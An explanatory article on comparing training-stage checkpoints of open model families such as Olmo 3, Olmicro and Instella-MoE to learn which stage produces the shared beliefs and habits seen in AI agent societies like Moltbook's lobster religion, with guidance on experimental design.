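# Using open training checkpoints to find which stage shapes agent-society behavior

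## Why compare training stages at all

A large language model is trained in several stages. It first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it to respond as an assistant, to favor some responses over others, and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at particular points during training. A researcher can run a simulated group of agents on one checkpoint after another and look for the stage at which a shared belief or habit first appears. There is still little direct evidence of this kind, and most of it comes from conversations between two agents, including a test on the checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

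An agent here is a language model running inside software that lets it act repeatedly. It reads and writes messages, and may use tools or keep notes. An agent society is two or more agents that interact over many turns, with or without memory, roles and shared spaces such as a forum. Cultural content means the beliefs, rituals, norms, vocabulary or stories that recur across the agents in a society, however the recurrence comes about. Agents may copy a prayer from one another, or each may arrive at it separately, since they often run on the same model.

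### A religion on Moltbook

That ambiguity became a public argument in early 2026. In late January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. People could read it but were supposed to post only through an agent. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a persistent personal assistant. Within days, some of them were posting scripture for Crustafarianism, a religion of lobsters and molting. Schlicht said the agents were creating a civilization, according to an NPR report that Michigan Public (2026) carried.

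*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured how big the religion was. The researchers searched a public archive covering nine days, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, for keywords in ten social categories, including religion. They found 50 religion-related forums. The Crustafarian forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Its doctrine was surprisingly complete for its age, with five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb, an account of consciousness as molting, and a promise that memory could persist through backups of SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality.

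The subscribers make up about 0.2 percent of the agents, and the posts about 0.1 percent of all posts, so the headline claim that "the agents" founded a religion rests on what a few dozen accounts did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching may also over- or under-count. They write that the religion emerged organically but leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

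The programmer Simon Willison told the *New York Times* that the bots "play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data, and that most of the output was slop. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argued that people were reading emergence into the text. The essayist Scott Alexander gave both sides some credit in *Best Of Moltbook*. He noted that Reddit is a major source of training data, so models placed in a copy of Reddit should be good at sounding like Redditors. Yet within twelve hours the agents had begun forming micronations and cultures. When he sent his own agent to the site, it wrote comments much like the others there, which counts against the idea that people had written everything themselves.

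Another possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran sentiment and emotion classifiers on about 232,000 posts. Two thirds were classified as neutral. Curiosity was the most common emotion after neutrality, at 10.4 percent, and anger was dominant in only 63 posts. Because confrontation is common on human platforms, they suggest that these results may reflect alignment training, which steers models away from hostile language. The inference is reasonable but weak, because a forum full of technical notes and cryptocurrency spam would score as neutral whoever wrote it. The religious material is similarly ambiguous. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Alexander likened it to "Spiralism", a vague creed of light and awakening that chatbots had already produced with human users. Anthropic had also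 reported that two copies of its model Claude, left to talk to each other, drift into expressions of cosmic bliss. A theme that recurs in such different settings probably comes partly from the models, but its recurrence does not show which part of their training produced it.

Owners may also influence what their agents post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, and treated a result below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell in the autonomous range and 54.8 percent in the human-influenced range. The account that announced the Church of Molt on January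 29 had irregular timing. Crustafarian content also fell from 0.51 percent of the total to 0.18 percent after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

This is good reason to doubt the romantic version of events, but it does not show that a person wrote the founding post. Li allows that unreliable hosting can also make an agent's activity irregular, and a fad can fade in a week on its own. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the restart. In one, the human-run accounts return first, and in the other, the timer-driven agents resume before their owners do. The founding agent's owner maintained that it all happened while he slept. Alexander suspected human help anyway, and *On Moltbook* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict of "more puppetry than autonomy". An owner with an idea to spread would not need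 converts either. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that flooding Moltbook with automated posts might be easier than relying on agents to pass a message on.

Some of the content has a simple explanation. OpenClaw began as Clawdbot, a lobster-themed assistant, so lobsters were part of the agents' surroundings from the start. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2 percent of content before the shutdown, but the platform's instruction file used the phrase and encouraged agents to share something they had helped their human with. Its frequency alone therefore doesn't show that agents developed a norm of speech. Researchers have to account for such instructions before they credit a behavior to training.

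### Whether the agents changed one another

If Moltbook had a culture in the ordinary sense, taking part in it should have changed the participants. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They define AI socialization as adaptation in an agent's observable behavior caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway.

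Their test of feedback works on successive blocks of posts, for instance ten at a time. Within a block they took the 30 percent of posts with the best net votes and the 30 percent with the worst. They represented each group by the average of its embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The question was whether the agent's next block moved toward its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. Writing *d* for the distance between two averages, they computed:

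net progress = [*d*(next, worst) − *d*(current, worst)] − [*d*(next, best) − *d*(current, best)]

A positive value means that the agent moved in the direction its audience rewarded. The real values centered on zero and were almost the same as those computed after randomly shuffling the votes within each block.

Li, Li and Zhou found the same thing for direct contact. When an agent commented on a post, they compared its own posts from before and after the comment to see whether they became more similar to the post it had commented on. Any increase in similarity was no greater than for random posts from the same day. They conclude that how an agent changes over time appears to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt.

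That result is evidence against broad cultural influence on Moltbook, but it is weaker evidence about Crustafarianism. A religion with 51 subscribers would barely affect platform-wide averages, and an agent that picked up one ritual phrase while continuing to post about software would look unchanged. Findings from earlier Moltbook studies are also mixed. In their review of those studies, Brach and colleagues report that agents drift from their assigned roles toward broader training-data behavior, but also shift their content toward what gets upvotes.

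### Why finished models cannot settle it

If the explanation does lie in "the underlying model or initial prompt", outside researchers can't separate the two on Moltbook. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents running on models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, with configuration files on their owners' private machines, where researchers can't read them. Even with every prompt in hand, "the model" would be too coarse an answer, because each of these models is a finished product that has been through every stage of training. An agent that writes a warm, curious verse about the sacred Claw draws on a model that has learned from both human scripture and assistant training, and researchers can't tell from the verse which of them mattered.

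Comparing two finished models does not show which training stage caused a behavior. Claude and GPT differ in their pretraining data, their size and every later stage, so a difference in their religious output could come from any of these. Asking the agent is no better. Alexander asked his agent whether its posts were sincere or imitation, and it answered that they were probably some mixture, but that answer came from the same training as the posts.

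More data from the forum doesn't help much either. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyzed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical regularities of human communities, such as a few posts taking most of the attention. That pattern might come from models that had absorbed human forum habits, or from any feed in which attention is scarce. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 122,438 posts and found a concentration of talk about identity and consciousness. They ask whether such talk is emergent reflection or a pattern in the training data. Counting topics describes the talk well but can't answer that question, since both explanations predict such talk.

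### The stages and what each could supply

A model whose training one can stop partway would help. The stages usually come in the order below, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The cultural effects are hypotheses about what to look for.

**Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. A training item might be a forum thread in which people share commandments for a joke church. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. The very large training corpus includes a great deal of human religious writing, sincere and otherwise, so pretraining could supply the forms of a religion, such as prophets, tenets, schisms and a creation story. Even the name "Crustafarianism" is modeled on Pastafarianism, a parody religion created by humans.

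**Midtraining** is a shorter, late phase of base training that uses selected data, such as algebra problems with solutions written out line by line. The data may also include instructions with answers. The base model, which is the model that comes out of pretraining and any midtraining, may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, although people tend to think of it as untouched by assistant training. A model could also pick up orderly lists of principles during midtraining.

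**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. If a user asks for help with a grandmother's eulogy, for instance, the example response might offer condolences, draft the speech and offer to revise it. After training on many thousands of such pairs, the model reliably answers as an assistant. In a society, this could make agents warm toward each other, which may matter more to a young religion than its theology does. Alexander noticed agents calling a post about a routine coding job "Brilliant" and "fantastic". An agent that announces a church to that audience is more likely to be encouraged than mocked.

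**Preference tuning** uses pairs of responses to the same request. For example, two eulogies might both be competent, one plain and the other tender and reflective, with a label marking the tender one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in the OLMo releases, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the model from the start of the stage as a reference. If the preferred responses are more tender across many pairs, the model will become more tender too, even if nobody wrote a rule favoring tenderness. A tendency that is barely noticeable in one answer could build up when agents reply to each other for fifty turns, plausibly producing a solemn or mystical tone.

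In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR), a model attempts a task and an automatic check scores each attempt. For example, the model might write several solutions when asked for the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13. A program compares each final answer with 9, the correct remainder, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the check covers only the final answer, training can also reinforce phrasing, length and habits of self-questioning that happen to accompany success. Training on arithmetic seems unlikely to produce a doctrine, but its side effects could still change how an agent society talks. For instance, agents might start treating every conversation as a problem to finish and cut short the idle talk in which a ritual might take hold.

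### The basic test

The test holds the society fixed and changes only the checkpoint. The researcher sets the number of agents, their prompts and memory, the forum and its rules, and the number of turns, then runs that society repeatedly on the base model and on the checkpoint from each later stage. Suppose the measure is the share of runs in which several agents come to repeat the same invented tenet. The stage effect is the difference in that share between a checkpoint and the one it was trained from. If societies of base models already repeat a tenet, the later stages are not necessary for the behavior, which supports the replay explanation. If the behavior first appears after SFT or DPO, assistant training has contributed something that human text alone did not supply in that setting. Because the researcher writes every prompt, no agent's owner can introduce religious ideas during a run,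 and any cue in the instructions, such as a mention of lobsters, is present at every stage. Testing whether the tenet needed a society at all requires running the same checkpoint with a lone agent.

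## Choosing a checkpoint suite

To measure a stage effect, a researcher needs both a checkpoint and its parent, and many popular models come without the parent. Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, has no released base model, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the third generation of OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). If a society of Qwen 3 32B agents invented a religion, nobody outside Alibaba could run the same society on the base model for comparison.

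### Degrees of openness

The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights but not the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has a public base model, so a researcher can compare societies run on the model before and after assistant training, but can't check what data it was trained on. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most strong open releases are still of this kind, with pretraining data and recipes undisclosed or only partly documented.

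A fully open model also comes with its data and code. If a ritual phrase first appears after DPO, the researcher can search the preference pairs for it, or repeat the stage without the pairs that contain it. Fully open models still differ in how often their checkpoints were saved. Some developers publish one checkpoint for each stage, while others publish one every thousand steps, where a step is a single update of the weights.

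### The main suites

Pythia, released in 2023, made this kind of research common. According to Ai2's post *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), researchers used Pythia's shared recipe and intermediate checkpoints to study how models memorize text and develop new capabilities. But Pythia is poorly suited to running an agent society today. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Ten agents writing one ordinary forum post each would fill it.

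Olmicro is Ai2's replacement for Pythia. It has five base models with a context length of 64K tokens and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 during the long-context extension of the four smaller models. Olmicro has no assistant training stages, so researchers can use it to find when a model becomes able to continue a creed or a forum argument, but not how SFT or DPO changes the model's behavior.

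Suites that cover the assistant stages are less common. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a writing tic in Mandarin, compared five open model families. All five had base and SFT checkpoints, but only Ai2's Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also had DPO checkpoints. Ai2 has since added Olmo 3 and 3.1, and in September 2026 the chipmaker AMD released Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with one checkpoint for each of six stages. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token.

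Apertus from Swiss AI, Marin from Stanford, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project are three other fully open families that divide base training into named phases. Their entries in the table below follow the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, so they may not include anything the developers have added since early 2026.

| Suite | Stages published | Checkpoints per stage | Sizes | Data released | Context length |
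|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO and RLVR, on top of Llama 3.1 | One | 8B and larger | Assistant stages only | At least 64K in the base model |
| OLMo 2 | Pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Many in pretraining, fewer later | 7B, 13B, 32B | All stages | 4K |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Many, but one for DPO | 7B, 32B | All stages | 8K, then 64K after extension |
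| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Instruct | SFT, DPO and RLVR, on top of Think SFT | Many, but one for DPO | 7B, 32B | All stages | 64K |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 RL-Zero | RLVR directly on the base model | A separate model for each type of task | 7B | All stages | 64K |
| Instella-MoE | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RL | One | 16B, of which 2.8B active per token | All stages | 4K, then 64K after extension |
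| Olmicro | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension | 1,707 in total | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | All stages | 64K after extension |
| Apertus | Three late phases of base training, plus an instruct model | At least one | 8B, 70B | Yes | At least 64K |
| Marin | Three base phases at 8B, two at 32B | At least one | 8B, 32B | Yes | No extension stage |
| K2-V2 | Pretraining, four later base stages, plus an instruct model | At least one | 70B | Yes | 128K |

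SmolLM3, a fully open 3B model from Hugging Face, went through SFT and preference tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it can't help with questions about that stage.

Context length limits the comparison. Before their long-context extensions, Olmo 3 had a context length of 8,192 tokens and Instella-MoE had one of 4,096. A society that includes earlier checkpoints of both models has to fit within the smaller limit at every stage, or the comparison will mix the effects of training with those of a longer context. Accuracy also falls before the context reaches its advertised length. On RULER, a test of finding and counting items in long texts, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Olmo 3 base model scored 94.9 at 4K tokens, 84.1 at 16K and 68.0 at 64K. An agent that drops a tenet late in a long run may simply have lost track of it.

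The phases in the last three rows do not always isolate one change either. Apertus's developers mixed long-context data into the fifth phase of training, so a difference between the fourth and fifth phases could come from the longer documents or from the rest of the new data. Instella-MoE's final checkpoint follows both reinforcement learning on instruction-following and a round of distillation, in which several teacher models guide the student. AMD published no checkpoint between the two, so the checkpoints don't separate their effects.

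### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 has the most complete set of training stages among models large enough to hold a conversation. Ai2 pretrained the 7B model on 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32B model on 5.5 trillion. About 76 percent of the mix was web pages and 14 percent was scientific PDFs, with the rest mostly code and mathematics. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens. The long-context extension then added 50 billion for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. Ai2 then trained three lineages from these base models.

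| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Base | Think SFT | Base |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 2.15 million examples | None |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 259,922 pairs | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 171,950 prompts | 13,300 prompts in the math run |

**Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. About two thirds of their SFT examples are mathematics or code, and only 4 percent come from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of general conversation. The example responses came mainly from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, Ai2 paired each response from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the larger model's response. Nobody judged the individual pairs for warmth or politeness, so any change of tone at this stage is a by-product of the difference between the two Qwen models.

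**Instruct** models answer directly, and they suit most agent societies better. WildChat and OpenAssistant supply about 14 percent of their SFT examples, and another 228,000 examples teach tool use. The preference data include pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. For half of those multi-turn conversations, a language model wrote the user's follow-up requests. The two responses in a pair differ only in the last turn, so the training rewards the quality of the next reply rather than of the whole conversation. In the chat and multi-turn pairs, Ai2 also limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens, because models otherwise learn from such data to be wordy. This limit will probably affect the number of words per post in a simulation.

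**RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, in separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, and in one mixed run. Comparing an RL-Zero model with the base model shows what reinforcement learning does on its own.

Not all rewards in Olmo 3's RLVR stage are verifiable. General chat makes up about a fifth of the Think prompts in this stage and 29 percent of the Instruct prompts, and a language model scores the responses to those prompts between 0 and 1. If agents become more agreeable after RLVR, those scores may be the cause, rather than the training on verifiable tasks such as math. The math and code runs of RL-Zero avoid this ambiguity because only programs score the responses.

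The chat prompts also contain cultural references from the users who wrote them. In a draft pool of 57,819 prompts, Ai2 found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki and 1,243 of Monika, two characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* whom WildChat users like to role-play with. It then limited each character to at most ten appearances. Without a record like this, a researcher who saw a recurring name in an agent society might think the agents had invented it.

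Olmo 3.1 makes it possible to compare different amounts of reinforcement learning. According to a December 2025 update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the institute resumed the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with more passes over the same data, extending the run from 750 steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. If a conversational habit comes from this stage, it should usually be stronger in 3.1 than in 3.0. The update also introduced a 32B Instruct model and longer RL-Zero runs for math and code.

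### Which checkpoint is the parent

A researcher who subtracts the base model's result from the Instruct SFT model's result will measure the combined effect of Think SFT and Instruct SFT, rather than the effect of Instruct SFT alone. Ai2 started Instruct SFT from the finished Think SFT checkpoint because doing so raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. This is easy to miss because the stage table in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* places Instruct SFT directly below the base model, and the model's entry on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, also lists the base model as its ancestor.

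Suppose that agents come to share an invented tenet in 5 percent of runs on the base model, 30 percent on Think SFT and 35 percent on Instruct SFT. The Instruct data should be credited with the 5-point rise from Think SFT, not the 30-point rise from the base model. The other 25 points belong to the earlier Think SFT stage, which is made up mostly of worked mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues write that the Instruct SFT models show no remnants of thinking traces, but this describes the form of the answers, and the earlier stage could still affect what the agents talk about.

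Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and RLVR stages are well documented, but Ai2 built the model on Llama 3.1, and outsiders can't inspect Llama's pretraining data or its midtraining. If Llama's base model already produces the tenet, a researcher can't check whether it learned the pattern from human religious forums or from chatbot transcripts. Tülu 3 is still useful for testing whether SFT or DPO adds anything to what the model did before that stage.

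Outside Ai2's releases, it is harder to tell which checkpoint a model was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, used 21 checkpoints, with one base, one SFT and one "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven lineages. Four of the aligned models had gone through DPO and the other three through some form of reinforcement learning, so the "aligned" label covers different training methods. In the SmolLM2 lineage, the SFT checkpoint's listed parent is a model with an 8K context, but the study compared it with the published 1.7B base model. Part of any difference between those two checkpoints could therefore have arisen before SFT began.

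Some official checkpoints combine the weights of two or more earlier ones. Ai2 made the final Think SFT model by averaging the weights of two runs with different learning rates (the size of each update). The 32B midtraining checkpoint also merges two runs, and the 32B base model averages the last three checkpoints of its long-context extension. This isn't a problem for comparing the ends of stages. But the final model isn't simply the next step after the intermediate checkpoints, so a sudden change at the last point of a curve may come from the averaging.

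Ai2 also chose which checkpoints to keep, partly by benchmark scores and partly by "vibe tests", a set of questions for judging a model's manner by eye. For Instruct, it ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best scores and one that did better on the vibe test, and then chose among the results. A stage effect in Olmo 3 therefore reflects some human taste as well as the training data.

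### Assistant text inside the base model

In Olmo 3, a good deal of assistant-like text enters during midtraining. The following breakdown of the mix is from Ettinger and colleagues, with related sources combined.

| Kind of text | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 billion | 5.0 billion from Flan, a collection of language tasks, and 1.1 billion from the Tülu 3 SFT data |
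| Reasoning traces | 8.3 billion | Step-by-step thinking, much of it from models such as QwQ, Gemini and o4-mini |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | Includes 5.9 billion from Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini turned into quiz questions |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | Problems, solutions and conversations about them |
| Code | 20.0 billion | Half of it synthetic Python |
| Web pages | 27.4 billion | High-quality and science-heavy pages |
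| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 billion | |

Instructions and reasoning traces together make up about 14 percent of the mix, and more than half of the mix is synthetic. Little of it resembles conversation with a helpful chatbot. Flan consists largely of templated exercises, and only the 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, about 1.45 million documents, are assistant conversations in the usual sense.

The long-context extension repeats some of this. For the 7B model, 33 billion of the extension's 50 billion tokens came from the midtraining mix, which would add nearly 5 billion tokens of instructions and traces if the proportions held. Ai2 also inserted exercises into long PDFs. An earlier assistant model, OLMo 2 Instruct, wrote these exercises as debates, game shows, dinner parties and other scenes. A base model that can sustain a conversation among several characters may therefore have been trained on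 similar text.

Ai2 deliberately left out the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In a trial with them, the model kept printing the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. Ai2 used blank lines between messages instead. The base model was therefore trained on the content of assistant conversations without the format that the later stages use.

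A tenet shared by societies of Olmo 3 base-model agents may not come from human text alone. To test that, a researcher needs the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before midtraining, because Ai2 deliberately kept chat data and question-answer pairs out of that first stage. If the tenet is absent at that checkpoint but present in the base model, that points to midtraining or the long-context extension, and the researcher can use the checkpoint between those two stages to tell which one introduced it.

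Even the pretraining checkpoint will have been trained on some chatbot output, because its web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Ai2 also trained a classifier to recognize good text and used it to decide which pages to keep and repeat. The classifier's positive examples included WildChat and UltraChat, which are collections of chatbot conversations. Pages that resembled them could score higher, and the best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times. Nobody has measured how much this shifts a model's manner, but any shift would be toward an assistant's.

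A researcher who needs a cleaner control can make one by repeating Olmo 3's midtraining from the end of pretraining with the instructions and traces removed. Ai2 recommends branching from a checkpoint to test a different recipe as one use of Olmicro, and the same approach works with Olmo 3. When Ai2 tested an earlier version of the midtraining mix with and without such data, the average benchmark score was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without it, so the stripped model should remain usable. At the reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, training the 7B model on 100 billion tokens would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $7,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour. A trial with a tenth of the data would cost about $700.

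### Where the checkpoints are sparse

For many questions, it is enough to compare the checkpoints from the end of each stage. Finding out whether a habit appears suddenly or gradually, though, requires checkpoints from within a stage. Olmo 3 has these for pretraining, SFT and RLVR. The SFT model card explains how to load an intermediate checkpoint by its step number, such as step 1,375. Ai2's card for the 32B Think DPO model has no such instructions and describes only the finished checkpoint.

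The gap matters because DPO may change an Instruct model's conversation more than any other stage. The 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. The 7B model's score rose from 21.8 to 43.3, then fell to 40.9. These scores are based on a judge's ratings of single answers, so they are little direct evidence about societies, but a researcher interested in tone would want to see how the model changes during DPO. A researcher can do this by repeating DPO from the released SFT checkpoint and saving more often. Ai2's data and code are public, and its full sweep of learning rates for the 32B Think model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job.

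Other researchers have already done something similar for SFT. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, reruns the first 100 steps of the 32B Think SFT recipe on Ai2's data in the original order, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The group made it to trace when the model starts to remark that it is being tested. These early steps are also a good place to look for social habits, since this is where a text predictor begins to answer as an assistant.

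A rerun closely resembles the original training run but does not reproduce it exactly. Small differences in hardware and software can make two runs diverge, and the official SFT model is also an average of two runs. It is therefore safer to compare the five checkpoints with one another than to treat them and Ai2's final model as stages of a single run. A simple check is to run the society on both step 0 and Ai2's own base model, which should behave alike.

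### Which suite fits which question

For most questions about shared beliefs, rituals or habits of talk, the 7B Instruct lineage of Olmo 3 is the best place to start. It has seven checkpoints, taken in order after pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and RLVR. The training data for every step between them is public. The 32B models follow the same lineage, so they can show whether a result occurs only in models that can barely follow the conversation.

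Olmicro suits questions about early learning, such as whether the ability to write a convincing creed appears gradually or all at once, and at what model size. Unlike Olmo 3, it uses a recurrent design in place of full attention in 80 percent of its layers, so a threshold found in one family may not hold in the other. A researcher could also run SFT on a small Olmicro model with chosen examples. Ai2 reports that even the smallest model can improve substantially at mathematics after a little further training, although that is far from taking part in a society.

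Two comparisons are useful for studying the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning. The 32B Think models 3.0 and 3.1 differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, while the 7B base model had none and its RL-Zero descendants had some. If a solemn or self-questioning style appears in both comparisons, reinforcement learning is a likely cause. If it appears only in the Think models, the SFT examples or the preference pairs are more likely to be involved.

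A result from Olmo 3 should then be tested on a second model family. Tülu 3 is the obvious candidate for SFT and DPO, but Ai2 reused its data in Olmo 3's midtraining and drew many of the later prompts from it, so the two could agree because of shared data. Instella-MoE is a better test because a different company, AMD, pretrained it from scratch and published the same sequence of stages. However, AMD and Ai2 both built their preference data by contrasting stronger responses with weaker ones, so a DPO effect that appears in both families may come from that method rather than from preference tuning in general.

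## Running the same society on every checkpoint

The 7B Instruct lineage of Olmo 3 has seven checkpoints to compare, and the society has to be the same on all of them. The researcher specifies the society, tries it on a few checkpoints, freezes every detail, and only then runs it on all seven.

### Fixing the society

The specification covers the scenario, the number of agents, their roles and memory, the turn limit, the opening prompts and the sampling settings. The wording of the instructions can also matter. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) told every agent that it was in a "vibrant online discussion forum" and should offer "thoughtful, insightful" opinions. All the models received the same words, so the instruction alone can't explain the differences between them. But it may have made all of them more earnest, so plainer instructions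 are safer in a study of tone.

The simplest memory is the full transcript, which every agent rereads before it writes. The transcript and the instructions together have to fit within the 8,192-token limit of the earliest Olmo 3 checkpoints.

Identifying an attractor state requires more than one opening prompt, because it is a state that conversations reach from different openings. Ko and Geiping used 20 debate topics. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) used 50 opening sentences from novels, news articles, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a chatbot.

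Temperature and top-p are sampling settings that control how random the text is. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common, and top-p cuts off the least likely ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every checkpoint removes one difference between them, but a result might hold only at that temperature, so some of the runs are worth repeating at another.

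The researcher first does pilot runs to check whether messages are too long, whether the agents can follow the conversation and whether the software separates their messages correctly. The pilots should include the earliest checkpoint, where most things go wrong. The researcher then freezes the prompts, code, measures and exclusion rules, and switches to openings that the pilots did not use. Running the checkpoints in random order, on the same software version, prevents the effect of a mid-study update from being mistaken for an effect of training stage.

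### Giving a base model a conversation to continue

The hardest step is getting a base model to take part at all. Assistant models receive conversations in a chat template, which puts special markers around each speaker's turn. SFT teaches a model to read this template and to end its own turn with a special token. A base model has usually learned neither. It doesn't produce the end-of-turn token, as *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) notes, so its text runs on to the length limit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish.

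There are three main options.

| Format | What the model receives | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template as it stands | Special markers around each message | Familiar to later checkpoints, but a base model may fail simply because it can't read the markers |
| Plain-text transcript | Names and messages, like a script | Readable at every stage, but later checkpoints lose the cue that SFT taught them |
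| Transcript with worked examples | The same, after a few short sample conversations | Steadies the base model, but agents may copy the tone or content of the samples |

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a plain-text format that worked for base models on tasks such as online shopping. The prompt lists the instructions and then the conversation so far, with a heading above each message. It ends with the heading for the model's own turn, so whatever the model writes next is its message. The software cuts the text as soon as the model starts a heading for someone else, because the model would otherwise go on to invent the user's reply too.

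On a test of multi-turn tool use, eight base models had an average success rate of 5.6 percent with the chat templates of their finished versions and 15.6 percent with the plain-text format. Six of the eight scored zero with the chat template. The other two, both from the Qwen3.5 family, could already use it. This ability probably depends on a base model's midtraining data, and Ai2 left chat-template markers out of the midtraining data for Olmo 3.

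Each agent in the society needs its own heading with a neutral name. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a LessWrong post about models talking to themselves, a reader noticed that a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had begun a message with "Human:" and then claimed to be a person. The reader suspected that the label came from Anthropic's chat template. Labels such as "Human" and "Assistant" could prompt similar claims in any society, but "Member 2" probably won't.

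Every checkpoint should also receive prompts in the same format. A researcher who gives the base model a transcript and the SFT model a chat template changes the prompt format along with the training stage. *Steering grids* acknowledges this problem in its comparison. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9 percent of the Qwen base model's answers to introspective questions and 34 percent of the finished model's, but only the finished model received chat-formatted prompts.

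Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated the effect of training from that of prompt format by running base and finished models in both plain text and the chat template. They tested which model better predicted people's choices in games such as bargaining. With each model in its usual format, the base model won 9.7 times as often as its finished counterpart. The ratio was 5.0 when both received plain text and 5.3 when both received the chat template. The base model therefore won most comparisons in every setup, but its advantage was smaller when the formats matched. The researchers read probabilities for a few set answers and generated no conversation, so only the experimental design carries over to an agent society.

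Oh and colleagues found that their common plain-text format lowered the finished models' scores on average, and they kept those models on their usual formats. For agent societies, the best arrangement is to run every checkpoint in plain text, then run those from SFT onward again in the chat template. A stage effect that appears in both runs is likely to be in the weights. One that appears only with the template may still be real, but it depends on a cue that training has linked to being an assistant.

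*LLM DNA* (2025) offers some support for the plain-text comparison. Its method identifies related models from their answers, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percent when the chat-tuned models received the same plain prompts as the base models.

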